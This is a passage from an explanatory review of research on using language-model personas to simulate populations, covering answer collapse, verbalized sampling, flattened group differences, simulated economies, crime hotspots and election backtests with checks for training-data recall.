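| | Separate personas | One request |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration (share of the most popular option) | 0.69 | 0.36 |
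| Entropy (higher means more varied answers) | 0.77 | 1.46 |

An entropy of 1.46 corresponds to an even split over about 4.3 options, and 0.77 to an even split over about 2.2. Özkan called a run collapsed if the separate personas' concentration was more than 0.15 above that of the single request. By this measure, 17 of the 20 runs collapsed. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers was 0.44. With a second model, GLM-5.2, it was 0.42.

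This comparison doesn't include any real answers to the scenarios, so it shows that the two approaches disagree but not which one is closer to what Turkish people would choose. Özkan acknowledges this in his limitations, although he claims in his abstract that the separate personas fail to reproduce the population's distribution. The single request probably makes the collapse look worse than it is, because it spread the answers too widely in his tests on survey questions. Still, comparisons with real people also find too little variety. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the most popular option drew 30% of human answers on average, compared with about 46% of the answers from each of the two models. In a large study of "digital twins" (personas that copy particular real people), Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of 164 outcomes.

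#### Which questions collapse most

Özkan then sorted 16 scenarios into three types: questions with one sensible answer, trade-offs between price and value, and matters of taste or identity. Collapse occurred in 76 to 100% of runs across the three types, but it was more severe for questions with one sensible answer. Having such an answer correlated with the concentration of choices at 0.55. This is a clear pattern, but it explains only about 30% of the variation in concentration, so the abstract's description of collapse as a "predictable function" of the scenario is too strong.

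Population segments differed most on questions involving trade-offs, where the average distance between them was 0.37, compared with 0.11 on questions with one sensible answer. Answers to questions of taste collapsed toward a single option in 92% of runs, although these questions have no correct answer. On one question about food, 96% of the personas picked the same option.

In the crime scenes described earlier, walking away is clearly the right answer. This may be why none of the roughly 7,500 personas in Country A who didn't use drugs stole the bag, and why theft fell to zero once the profile mentioned a year in prison.

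### Verbalized sampling

Özkan's single request uses verbalized sampling, a technique that Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025. The model lists the possible answers with a probability for each, instead of giving just one answer. Asked what share of the drivers above want a higher speed limit, the model might answer 65%. This can work because a model may predict that people are divided even if it always gives the same answer when responding as one of them.

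Özkan tested the technique on real Turkish survey questions with three models from different developers. He scored the fit from 0 to 100, where 100 means the simulated and human distributions are identical and each point below 100 represents 0.01 of total variation distance. Verbalized sampling scored 6.8 to 10.1 points higher than ordinary silicon sampling. The spread ratio was 0.40 to 0.56 with ordinary sampling and 1.26 to 1.37 with verbalized sampling.

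The simulated answers had therefore gone from varying too little to varying too much. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a standard deviation ratio of 0.5 means the simulated answers have a quarter of the human variance, and a ratio of 1.3 means they have about 70% too much. The excess variation is the smaller error, but it appeared in all three models.

Özkan tried two corrections. The first, sharpening, makes large probabilities larger and small ones smaller. It brought the ratio closer to 1 but lowered the fit by four points, because it also moves the average. For example, if the probabilities of the answers 1 to 5 are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, the average answer is 3.5. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% reduces the spread but raises the average to 3.9. The second correction, which worked better, uses the distribution closest to the original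 that has less spread but the same average. It brought the ratio down to 1.11 and improved the fit by another 2.1 points. Both corrections depend on knowing how far the spread of the model's answers is from the human spread, so a researcher needs at least some real answers to similar questions.

Adding a backstory lowered fit by 10 to 11 points and reduced the spread ratio to between 0.20 and 0.37. Özkan attributes this to the model slipping into role-play.

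Verbalized sampling also loses much of the benefit of census-based personas. A single request for the whole population returns only the share of people giving each answer, so a researcher can't break the answers down by age or job, or follow the same person from one question to the next. The accuracy of the profiles no longer matters, because the prompt only names the population. Özkan's tests suggest that the model also recalls some of the answer from its training data.

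His solution is to get the distribution of answers from one request, then assign the answers to personas so that the totals match the distribution and each answer suits the persona's profile. This restores the variety and takes one request per question. But any difference between subgroups then comes from the assignment rule, so the rule has to be checked separately against real subgroups.

A compromise would be to ask the model for one distribution per demographic group and weight the groups by their census shares. Silicon sampling uses the same formula, but it estimates P(V | B) from simulated individuals instead of getting it directly from the model. The Korean dataset has 204 combinations of sex, age group and province, so this approach would take 204 requests per question instead of a million.

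### Errors that cancel out

Typical answers also exaggerate or understate the differences between subgroups, depending on the question. In this example, half the population is under 50, half is 50 or over, and each persona gives the typical answer for its age group.

| Share saying yes | Under 50 | 50 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A, real | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Question A, simulated | 100% | 0% | 50% |
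| Question B, real | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Question B, simulated | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On question A, the simulation is 45 points too high for younger people and 45 points too low for older people, so the errors cancel and the total is exactly right. The simulated gap between the age groups is 100 points instead of the real 10. On question B, the same rule removes a 10-point gap and gets the total badly wrong.

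The simulation's correct total on question A also depends on the current sizes of the groups. If the population ages until 60% are 50 or over, the real total drops by one point to 49%, while the simulated total drops to 40%. A researcher who had checked only the original total would forecast a large change in opinion that never happens.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, were among the first to show that good averages can hide errors like these. They had ChatGPT rate 11 social and political groups as respondents to the American National Election Studies would. ChatGPT's average ratings were close to the real ones, but its individual ratings varied less. They also ran the same regressions on the real and synthetic answers to estimate how ratings depend on traits such as age or party. About half of the coefficients differed significantly,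 and about a third of those had the opposite sign. A researcher using the synthetic answers could therefore conclude that older people like a group less when they actually like it more. Newer models make the same kind of error.

On both questions in the table, everyone in an age group gives the same answer. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) call this loss of diversity "flattening" in *Large Language Models that Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*. They compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic identities. They argue that training rewards the most likely text instead of the full range of what a group's members say. Online text also rarely identifies its author's background, so a model can't easily separate what members of a group say from what outsiders say about them. A simulated group of disabled people could therefore reflect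 what people without disabilities imagine disability is like.

### Beliefs that fit together too well

Models also misjudge how far a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others, which political scientists call constraint. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. The simulated people's beliefs were substantially more constrained than those of real Americans, and demographic traits accounted for much more of the constraint. The models overemphasised the main dimension of disagreement and lacked many of the weaker patterns found in people.

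*Answering the persona, not the person* measured something similar with 15 questions from the European Social Survey. It estimated the effective number of dimensions in the answers, which would be 15 if answers to different questions were all unrelated and 1 if they all moved together. The estimate was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for one model and 5.3 for the other.

This changes how many people hold a mixture of views. Suppose half of a population supports longer prison sentences and half supports more police. If the correlation between the two views is 0.26, about 37% of people hold exactly one of them. If it is 0.57, only about 22% do. Park and colleagues found that attitudes and ideology had a correlation of 0.26 in real people and 0.57 in demographic personas. A campaign that wanted to reach people with mixed views would find too few of them in the simulated population.

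Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, looked for the same problem in personality. They told three models to be high or low on each of six traits, such as honesty or extraversion, and gave them a 100-question personality test. All three models followed instructions about single traits. The researchers then compared how the traits correlated with one another in the models and in people. The agreement was 0.43 for the best model and 0.06 for the worst, compared with 0.56 between people from different countries. The low agreement is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because they set the traits independently of one another, so a model that followed the instructions perfectly would show no correlation between traits.

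Simulated respondents can also overstate how closely behaviour follows belief. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi and Youn (2026) found that they exaggerated the link between believing misinformation and sharing it.

### The part of behaviour that a profile explains

In November 2026, *Answering the persona, not the person* proposed a common explanation for these findings. It argues that a model acts less like a person with the given profile than like a judge estimating what such a person would typically say. The model's answers therefore reproduce the part of human behaviour that the profile predicts and leave out most of the rest.

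The study tested this on 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. It built a persona from 31 of each respondent's answers, including the 21 values, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 other questions as that person. A regression then measured how well the 31 traits predicted the people's answers and the models' answers. The table shows variances as fractions of the human variance.

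| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by the profile | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The traits explain less than a fifth of how people's answers vary. The rest comes from what the profile leaves out, such as personal history, mood and misread questions. In the models, the unexplained part mostly disappears and the explained part is two to three times too large. The spread ratio can therefore mislead. Gemini's total of 0.872 gives a ratio of 0.93 (its square root), which looks nearly perfect, but most of that spread consists of exaggerated differences between profiles.

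Measurement error in surveys is unlikely to fully explain why human answers look less predictable than GPT-5-mini's. According to the study's calculations, it would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to close the gap, which is implausible for a well-tested survey.

Repeating the questions didn't produce the missing variation. GPT-5-mini answered every question three times for each of 1,000 personas, and the variation between its attempts was only 12% of the variation in people's answers that their profiles don't explain.

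The models do not predict individuals accurately either. The study used the regression, trained on other respondents' answers, to estimate the expected human answer for each profile. The models' answers had correlations of 0.59 and 0.55 with this estimate, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. But the models' correlations with the answers of the specific people they were imitating were only 0.28 and 0.26, lower than the regression's 0.44. If human answers to a question already exist, a simple statistical model can predict individuals better than these language models do.

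The models also weighted the traits differently than people did, relying on whichever trait sounded most like the question. On support for reducing income differences, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of what the profile explained in GPT-5-mini's answers but only 14% in people's, where country mattered most. When the study removed the three most influential traits from each of 1,000 profiles, the share of GPT-5-mini's most popular answer rose from 45% to 55%. Census-based personas include no personal values, so their answers may be even more uniform than those in the main test.

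Some of this may depend on the prompt, which always listed the values immediately before the question. That order could make a model rely on the values more, and the study didn't test any others.

### Can a fixed persona react to its situation?

Another November 2026 paper, Harry and Feng's *Personas Are Not People*, aims to prove the stronger claim that no simulation with fixed personas can reproduce how particular people react to particular situations, however detailed the personas or large the model.

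They give the example of a city that tests a flood warning on simulated residents. A real resident may ignore a text message from the city but leave immediately when a neighbour knocks on the door. A persona that "distrusts authorities" might ignore every version of the warning, and one without that trait might obey them all.

The proof concerns what remains of a person's behaviour after removing two averages:

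R = Y − (the person's average) − (the situation's average) + (the overall average)

Suppose Ana's willingness to leave is 2 out of 5 after the text message and 4 after the neighbour's visit, while Ben's is 3 both times. The average is 2.5 for the message, 3.5 for the visit, and 3 for each person and overall. Ana's R for the message is 2 − 3 − 2.5 + 3 = −0.5, so after the message she is half a point less willing to leave than these averages predict. Harry and Feng split R into a part that is typical of people like Ana and a remainder, Δ, that is specific to her.

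A fixed-persona system receives only the persona and the situation, so its output can depend only on those two inputs and random noise. If neither input contains information about Δ, the output can't correlate with Δ, whatever the model does with them.

This result mainly assumes that neither the persona nor the situation in which a person appears carries any information about Δ beyond the person's type and demographics. The proof also requires that people are sampled independently and that personas are written without regard to the situations. The result follows quite directly from these assumptions, but Harry and Feng argue that it still means a larger model could not close the gap.

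The assumption about personas is reasonable when a profile is a short list of demographic traits. But a profile could include the sentence "I ignore messages from the city, but I trust my neighbours". That sentence never changes, yet the model can use it to predict how Ana reacts to each messenger. Harry and Feng accept that a persona built from someone's responses in different situations would break the assumption. The obstacle is therefore missing information, and because fixed personas can supply some of it, the claim that no amount of detail can help is too strong.

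They also derive a limit for cases in which the assumptions hold only approximately:

|Cov(R of the simulation, Δ)| ≤ 4M² × √((ε₁ + ε₂) ÷ 2)

Here M is the largest possible size of R and Δ, and ε₁ and ε₂ measure how much information about Δ the persona and the situation leak. The limit is loose. A total leak of 0.01 allows a covariance of up to 0.28 M². At a total leak of 0.125, the limit reaches M², the largest covariance such quantities can have, so it no longer rules anything out. For two variables that follow bell curves, that much shared information corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. A long interview could plausibly reveal that much about how someone reacts to different situations.

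Harry and Feng also tested the idea on 1,667 Reddit users, with three posts from each in different forums and personality scores for every post. Only about 1% of the variation in the real scores was between people, and the rest was within each person across posts. With fixed personas, 91% was between people. Part of this gap is probably because there is little evidence of personality in one post, which would make the real scores noisy. With fixed personas, the correlation between the simulated and real person-specific reactions was 0.026, consistent with the proof. But it was 0.004 for their own alternative, in which each situation activates a different identity. Their test couldn't reliably detect correlations below about 0.04, so it doesn't show that the alternative is better.

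The other test used a published survey of how 829 Black adults in the US rated advertisements for a clinical trial. In the survey, the effect of one advertising theme depended on how much people trusted the healthcare system, and all six coefficients describing this relationship were negative. Fixed personas matched the direction of five of the six. When Harry and Feng added one neutral sentence that mentioned the theme, the personas matched none. Guessing would match five or more about 11% of the time if the coefficients were independent, so the original match means little. Harry and Feng's own design matched only two. The fixed personas' average appeal ratings stayed close to 2, 3 and 4 for people with low, medium and high trust, whatever the theme.

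The proof matters less for census-based personas than it seems to, because these personas are fictitious and have no real person whose Δ they could match. A simulated population needs the right number of people who react differently to the neighbour and the text message, but it doesn't matter which people they are. Harry and Feng state that the proof doesn't cover the overall amount of this variation, so a fixed-persona simulation could in principle get it right. Their experiments and the European study suggest that current models don't get it right.

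### When an accurate average is enough

Many decisions depend only on a total. A bakery can order flour if it knows how many loaves it will sell, without knowing who will buy them. *Answering the persona, not the person* accepts synthetic respondents for testing question wordings and comparing broad segments of a population. According to Kutzner and colleagues, a simulation with an accurate average can support a claim about that average for the same question, population, model and prompt, but not a claim about variation or the effects of a policy.

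Answers that vary too little can still give the right average, because the average of everyone's expected answer equals the average of everyone's actual answer. If a model reported that 22% of the ambulance drivers and 62% of the other drivers want a higher speed limit, the total would be exactly 60%, without any information about individuals beyond their group. But this works only if the model returns an expected value, such as a probability or a position on a scale. If it returns each group's most common answer instead, the total becomes 95%, the share of drivers who don't drive ambulances. Low variety is therefore less of a problem for probabilities and numerical ratings than for forced choices with one answer per persona.

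The expected values also have to be right on average, and they often aren't. In the European study, Gemini's average answers were off by 0.44 human standard deviations and GPT-5-mini's by 0.50. If answers follow a bell curve, an upward shift of 0.5 standard deviations raises the share above the human midpoint from 50% to 69%. When asked about politics, 33% of people said they were "quite interested", compared with 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. The averages for life satisfaction were much closer, with errors of 0.09 and 0.02.

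Comparisons between options are safer than estimates of absolute levels, because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change their order. This helps explain the good results in market research. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a study of laptops by Brand and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for more storage and memory were 64 to 90% of the human figures. A manufacturer relying on these estimates could learn that people value both features, but it would set its prices too low. In the Colgate-Palmolive surveys described earlier, the method was also judged mainly by how well it ranked products.

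The defence is weakest for rare behaviour. Theft is atypical in almost every demographic group, so a model that gave every group its typical answer would simulate no theft. In the four-country crime study, Qwen came close to Country A's official theft rate mainly because stealing was the typical choice for one small group, unemployed drug users.

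## Matching economic, election and city records, and ruling out recall

Crime rates are a hard test for a simulated population because nobody knows the true rates. Governments record unemployment, election results and the locations of reported crimes more completely, so simulations of these should be easier to check. Judging each simulation requires knowing what statistics went in, what the researchers compared the output with, and how well a simple prediction would have done.

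### Simulated economies

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) built one of the first simulated economies run by language-model personas. It used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but later studies built on the design. Its 100 agents had ages drawn from the 2018 US population aged 18 to 60, and wages drawn from a distribution fitted to 2018 US data. GPT-3.5 made up their names and job titles. In every month of a 20-year simulation, each agent read a paragraph about its job offer, taxes, savings, prices and interest rate. It then gave its willingness to work and the share of its money it would spend on essential goods, each as a number between 0 and 1.

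Equations determined everything else. Wages and prices rose by a random amount if agents wanted more goods than were in stock, and fell if goods were left over. A simulated bank set the interest rate once a year based on inflation and unemployment.

Li and colleagues used American statistics as inputs, but they compared the results with two patterns from economics textbooks, not American data. The Phillips curve says that wages rise more slowly when unemployment is high, and Okun's law says that output growth falls when unemployment rises. The simulated economy showed both patterns, with correlations of −0.62 and −0.92 respectively. Unemployment mostly stayed between 2% and 12%, and inflation settled between −5% and 5%. Older simulations with rule-based agents fluctuated much more, and a rule-based baseline produced a Phillips curve that sloped the wrong way.

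The Okun result is much less impressive than it looks, because it follows from how the simulation defines output. Each working agent produces 168 units a month, and nothing else affects production. A year's real GDP (output valued at constant prices) is therefore

real GDP = P₀ × 168 × 12 × 100 × (1 − u)

where P₀ is the price in the first year and u is the unemployment rate. If unemployment rises from 4% to 8%, output has to fall by 4.2%, because 0.92 ÷ 0.96 = 0.958. This would be true even if the agents decided whether to work by flipping coins. In a real economy, Okun's law is a finding, because working hours and productivity can change too.

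When fewer agents work, they produce fewer goods, and the shortage pushes wages up, which is the opposite of the Phillips curve. The simulation reproduces the curve only if agents also cut their spending by enough, as the GPT-3.5 agents did. Li and colleagues see this as evidence of human-like decisions.

But the prompt gave the agents a lot of help, such as stating that their expected wage had fallen "due to the deflation of the labor market" and asking them to consider broader economic trends. GPT-3.5 was trained on plenty of text about people saving money in a downturn. When Li and colleagues removed the module that supplied the personal profiles and economic descriptions, unemployment barely moved from year to year. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a proposed set of standards for simulated societies, treats any outcome that the prompt determines as an artefact of the method. EconAgent's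 prompt doesn't go that far, because it never tells agents to spend less when jobs are scarce, but it does describe their situation in an economist's terms.

Li and colleagues also simulated the pandemic by adding a sentence about the national emergency that the US government declared in March 2020. Simulated unemployment jumped, as it did in reality, but GPT-3.5's training data ran into 2021 and so included accounts of what followed the declaration. The simulated jump differed in size from the real one, and simulated unemployment stayed high after 2021, although the real rate had fallen to about 4% by the end of that year. Li and colleagues put this down to the lack of government support measures in their simulation.

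#### Longer checklists

In *SimCity*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed economy, in which language models also run the firms, the central bank and the government. They argued that earlier studies were hard to compare because each picked a few patterns to reproduce, so they compiled a checklist. It includes the Phillips curve, Okun's law, the Beveridge curve (job vacancies are scarce when unemployment is high) and Engel's law (richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food). SimCity reproduced every pattern on the list.

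A longer checklist of patterns is a better test, but the simulation's set-up can still build in some of them. SimCity, for example, requires every household to spend a minimum amount on certain essential goods. If the minimum is $300 a month, it is 30% of a $1,000 monthly income and 10% of a $3,000 one, so the poorer household will spend a larger share on essentials unless the richer one chooses to spend far more than the minimum.

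#### An economy where agents set the prices

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, did not use an equation to adjust wages and prices. They put 100 agents in a simulated version of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses. Some agents own businesses and can change their prices and wages. The agents aren't census-based personas, but the study tests whether wages and prices respond to demand, as EconAgent assumes.

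When Regmi and colleagues raised the arrival rate of tourists twelvefold, business revenue rose by a factor of 4.6, but wages rose only 3%, which is within chance variation. Agents changed the price of about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items. In a typical run, they used the price-setting tool about 18 times in 28,000 actions.

Regmi and colleagues also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. After 13 simulated days, the agents had spent an estimated 3 to 4% of the money, compared with 20 to 50% for human households. Part of this gap probably comes from the short period, because economists usually measure spending from a windfall over months. But the gap is large, and like the price data, it suggests that the agents are passive unless something in the prompt or the program pushes them to act.

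Regmi and colleagues found that replacing the language model changed every outcome they measured, while deleting the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any of them. The results depend heavily on the choice of model, as they did with Qwen and Llama in the four-country crime study.

### Where crimes happen in four US cities

In *CrimeMind*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict where crimes happen rather than how many there are. They simulated Chicago, Dallas, Los Angeles and New York, dividing them into census block groups, neighbourhoods that usually have 600 to 3,000 people. The inputs were 2019 figures on income, race, sex and population density for each block group, plus Google Street View images. The simulation had 4,000 ordinary residents, 1,000 potential offenders and 500 police officers.

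In a simulation by Zeng and colleagues, potential offenders move around the city, and a language model decides at each step whether they commit a crime. The prompt is organised around routine activity theory, which holds that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone who could prevent it. The program fixes the number of potential offenders, and the researchers rescale the crime counts before comparing them, so the simulation doesn't test how common crime is. The researchers therefore don't need to convert the model's decision in one tempting scene into a yearly crime rate.

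The main measure is the share of the fifth of block groups with the most actual crime that are also in the top fifth in the simulation. Picking block groups at random would score about 20%.

| Real hotspots found | Agents deciding at random | Best older model | CrimeMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 29% | 42% | 52% |
| Dallas | 25% | 35% | 47% |
| Los Angeles | 26% | 30% | 41% |
| New York | 22% | 33% | 38% |

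This is a real improvement. Zeng and colleagues report a gain of up to 24% over the strongest competitor, which is the relative gain in Chicago. The same calculation gives about 36% in Dallas and Los Angeles and 15% in New York. However, their statement that CrimeMind beats every competitor on every measure is wrong. In each of the four cities, an older model had a smaller average error, a simulated distribution of crime closer to the real one, or both.

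The comparison leaves out the most obvious baseline, last year's crime map. Crime hotspots tend to stay in the same places, so that map would probably show most of this year's. A simulator that doesn't need crime records could still be useful for a city that has none, but all four of these cities publish theirs.

#### Calibration to human safety ratings

Zeng and colleagues checked one input, an image-reading model's ratings of how safe each street looked, against the ratings of ten people on 100 images. The correlation was 0.42 at first. It rose to 0.79 after they had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite the rating instructions based on how well the model's scores agreed with the human ones. They set aside 30 of the images for evaluation. A correlation of 0.79 on 30 images has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.90, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

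This calibrates how agents see a street, but not how they decide whether to rob someone on it. In Chicago, the full model found 52% of hotspots. That share fell to 47% without the safety scores, and to 50% without the census figures and other fixed neighbourhood data. Without the criminological theory in the prompt, it fell to 36%, below the 41 to 42% that three older rule-based models found. So CrimeMind's advantage comes mostly from a theory that the researchers wrote into the prompt, and little of it comes from population statistics.

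Zeng and colleagues also simulated a 2020 plan to reduce violent crime in Dallas. Crime fell by 34%, from 7,926 incidents to 5,218. But they modelled the plan partly by arresting the ten most active offenders at every step, which over 50 steps could remove up to half of the 1,000 potential offenders. Removing that many would reduce crime under almost any model of behaviour.

### Why reproducing a known pattern is weak evidence

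Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how 35 studies of interacting language-model agents checked their results. In 14 studies, a main check was whether the results matched well-known social patterns, such as people with similar views clustering together. Another 15 used only subjective checks, in which someone judged whether the output looked right. Most studies relied on a single run, and none did the sensitivity analysis needed to show whether small changes in the set-up would change the result.

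Their basic objection, which predates language models, is that showing a mechanism can produce a pattern doesn't show that it did, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. In Schelling's model, people's preferences about their neighbours produce a segregated city. Larooij and Törnberg point out that the dominant explanations among social scientists are discriminatory lending and other forms of structural racism. A map of the city wouldn't show which explanation is right, but the right policy depends heavily on the answer.

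Language models make the problem worse because their training data includes textbook economics. Rule-based agents aren't trained on descriptions of the Phillips curve, so it is at least mildly interesting when a hundred of them produce one. GPT-3.5 was trained on many descriptions of the curve and the behaviour behind it, so agents that run on it may reproduce the curve from recall.

Suppose, for illustration, that a simulation that models households well would produce a Phillips curve 95% of the time, and that a bad simulation whose language model learned about the curve in training would produce one 80% of the time. Seeing the curve would then multiply the odds that the simulation is good by only 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. If bad simulations produced the curve only 10% of the time, seeing it would multiply the odds by 9.5.

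A test should also be relevant to the simulation's purpose. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of simulated social media platforms. Researchers build these to study the effects of algorithms, but often check them by comparing the style of the posts with real ones. An algorithm's effects depend mostly on when and how users react to each other, which comparing style doesn't test.

### Elections the model has read about

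Election results are better targets than textbook curves because they are exact and exist for every region. But they are also in the training data, so a model can recall a known figure instead of deriving it from the personas. A recalled total looks the same as one produced by good simulation.

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election with four OpenAI models. For each of 3,880 survey respondents, the models received ten traits, such as age, education, district and household income, and returned the probability that the person voted and a probability for each party. Neruda and colleagues multiplied the two probabilities for each respondent and added up the products to get each party's total. This avoided the forced choices that push simulated totals towards the typical answer. They report that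 the models reproduced the official result with low average error.

All four models had training data that extended to at least October 2023, two years after the election, so the data may include its results. Neruda and colleagues therefore added two baseline prompts. One described a resident of Czechia and nothing else, and the other asked directly for the turnout and result. They also ran both prompts for each region, which matters because the profiles name the person's region and the training data may include regional results. The personas are informative only to the extent that they do better than these baselines. Every election simulation should include such baselines, which take very little compute.

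#### The Turkish backtest

Özkan ran a test of this kind on a past Turkish election, using the World Values Survey respondents described earlier. He tried to predict the vote shares from the respondents' values, without telling the model which party anyone preferred.

| | Total variation distance from the official result |
|---|---|
| Model asked for the whole distribution | 0.051 |
| Respondents' own reports of their vote | 0.095 |
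| Pooled choices of individual personas | 0.454 |

The single request came within about five points of the result, while the respondents' own answers were almost ten points off on the same measure. This is suspicious because survey respondents aren't a perfect cross-section of voters. A method that really based its estimate on these people would inherit some of their error, and would need luck to beat their answers by this much. Özkan concludes that the model remembered a well-known result.

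The individual personas failed in the opposite way. The largest party won 42.6% of the actual vote but 88.0% of the personas' votes, and the votes were similarly concentrated in every model Özkan tried. He thinks this happens because the survey leaves out what decides many votes, such as identity and attitudes to particular candidates. Supporters of two quite different parties can have almost the same values, so a model that picks the typical answer for a set of values will assign nearly all of these voters to the larger party.

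So a model can recall a national total when asked for it directly and still fail to reproduce it through personas. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, found a related problem for the 2021 German election. They examined the internal components that push 14 open models towards naming each party, and found that different kinds of personas activated these components much too similarly.

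#### Leaks through the researcher

Researchers who know the real result can also let it influence how they design a simulation. Ball and colleagues found that, in some models, rewording a persona without changing its meaning altered the predicted vote considerably. Suppose a researcher tries ten wordings and gets shares of 35%, 37%, 39% and so on up to 53% for a party. If the real share was anywhere between 34% and 54%, one of the wordings will be within a point of it. If the researcher then reports that wording as the method, the match is not evidence that the method works, even if the model's training data contained nothing about the election.

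### Testing for recall

One way to test whether a model is reasoning about people is to change a relevant detail in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. When Özkan did this with Turkish survey questions, the average answer moved by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale. Taken alone, this would look like evidence that the model reasons from the circumstances in the prompt.

He then ran a placebo, a change that should not affect the answer, and it moved the average by 1.49 points, more than the relevant change did. The model was therefore reacting to the prompt being changed at all, so the first result can't count as evidence of reasoning. The test used only a handful of changes, so the exact sizes of the effects don't mean much. Still, researchers who report that a simulation responds to a policy should have to show that it responds less to an irrelevant sentence. The punishment ladder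 in the four-country crime study had no such control.

His other checks gave mixed results. Predictions for particular groups were less accurate than the national distribution the model remembered, and the predicted differences between groups matched reality 62% of the time. But personas built from five of a respondent's values predicted ten other attitudes better than demographics alone did, by about three points on his 100-point scale of fit. Recall of national totals can't easily explain that improvement, because the model could recall the same totals when using the demographic personas.

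These controls are rare. Özkan cites a review of 53 studies in which only one controlled for this kind of leakage.

#### Telling the model to forget

*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether researchers can simply instruct a model to ignore what it knows. The study paired each of 178 obscure but real products, substances and organisations with an invented item that had a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a fibre supplement. Personas rated both from 1 to 7 after reading that they had never heard of the item.

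The prompt said the personas didn't know the items, and in 96 questions to each of two models, no persona claimed to know a real one. But the models' own knowledge affected the ratings. Real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their twins, and this gap appeared in all five models, which were recent ones from OpenAI and Google. Household chemicals with a bad record scored 0.57 points lower than their twins.

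The effect is fairly small, and some of it may come from the names, because the matching was imperfect and a real name may sound more trustworthy. Lee and colleagues had no ratings from real people who had never heard of the items. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to trust a prompt that tells the model to pretend an election hasn't happened yet. Asking a persona what it knows is also a bad way to detect recall.

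#### Disguising names

Another option is to hide what the question is about. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) does this for classic experiments on human behaviour. One version of the materials rewords everything except names and numbers, and another replaces the names of people, places and institutions with generic descriptions. The benchmark also measures how often models identify the original study, and this didn't predict how well they simulated it, which is evidence against their succeeding only by remembering. That evidence is weaker for elections, because a model can recognise a famous experiment without remembering how many participants gave each answer, whereas vote shares are the main thing people write about an election.

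He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ABSClaw*, removed place names and event names from two simulations of real events. One covered road traffic at 24 sites in southern Finland during a storm. Giving each site its own weather and road data, instead of the average for all sites, reduced the error in traffic flow from 37 to 33 points. The other covered the spread of news about the Higgs boson's discovery through a network of 768 agents, and the error was 28% lower with the real network of contacts than with a randomised one. Neither test is about personas, but names could be removed from a simulated election or crime map in the same way. A model may still recognise an unnamed country from a familiar list of issues and parties.

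### Elections after the training cutoff

The cleanest way to rule out recall is to have the model predict something that happened after its training data ended. Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, did this for the 2024 US presidential election, using a model whose training data ended in June 2024. In each of nine states, they polled 1,000 personas from the collection in which model-written details had pushed simulated votes to the left.

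With personas that had only census traits, GPT-4.1 picked the right winner in eight of the nine states, missing Nevada. Six of the nine were not swing states. A forecast that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have been right in seven, missing Nevada and Pennsylvania. When the profiles also had model-written details such as income and marital status, GPT-4.1 was right in only five states.

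The simulation predicted winners much more accurately than vote shares. In California, GPT-4.1 gave Kamala Harris 98.2% of the vote and Donald Trump none, while the real shares were 58.7% and 38.5%. A campaign using the simulation to find Republican votes would have overlooked more than a third of the state's voters. All of the Black personas voted for Harris, compared with 83% of real Black voters. Once again, the simulation reproduced a group's typical answer instead of the range of answers within it.

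Li and Yao also tried to predict the votes of 2,882 real survey respondents. GPT-4.1 predicted 61.0% of the votes correctly, and logistic regression, a simple statistical model, predicted 64.8%. Guessing "Harris" every time would have been correct for 53%.

Testing a model on events after its training cutoff doesn't rule out all recall. GPT-4.1's training data couldn't have included the 2024 results, but it included a great deal about how California usually votes. A correct prediction in a safe state may come from the state's name rather than the persona. Post-cutoff tests are most informative in places where the usual pattern changed.

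#### The Scottish election of May 2026

The most recent of these tests, by He and colleagues, reduces this problem by simulating an election held five months after the later of its two models' training cutoffs, with web search turned off. The test covered the regional-list vote in the Scottish Parliament election of 7 May 2026. The researchers drew personas from census data for each of the 73 constituencies and simulated 60 voters per constituency, five times.

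The control used exactly the same personas but shuffled them among the constituencies. The average total variation distance between simulated and real party shares was 16.90 points with the personas shuffled and 9.05 points with each one in its correct constituency. Correct placement gave a lower error in 68 of the 73 constituencies. Recall of the result can't explain this improvement, and general knowledge of Scottish politics probably can't either, since the models had the same knowledge in both conditions. The improvement must come mostly from the match between a constituency and the people in it. Among the tests described here, this is the best evidence that census traits contribute something to a simulated total.

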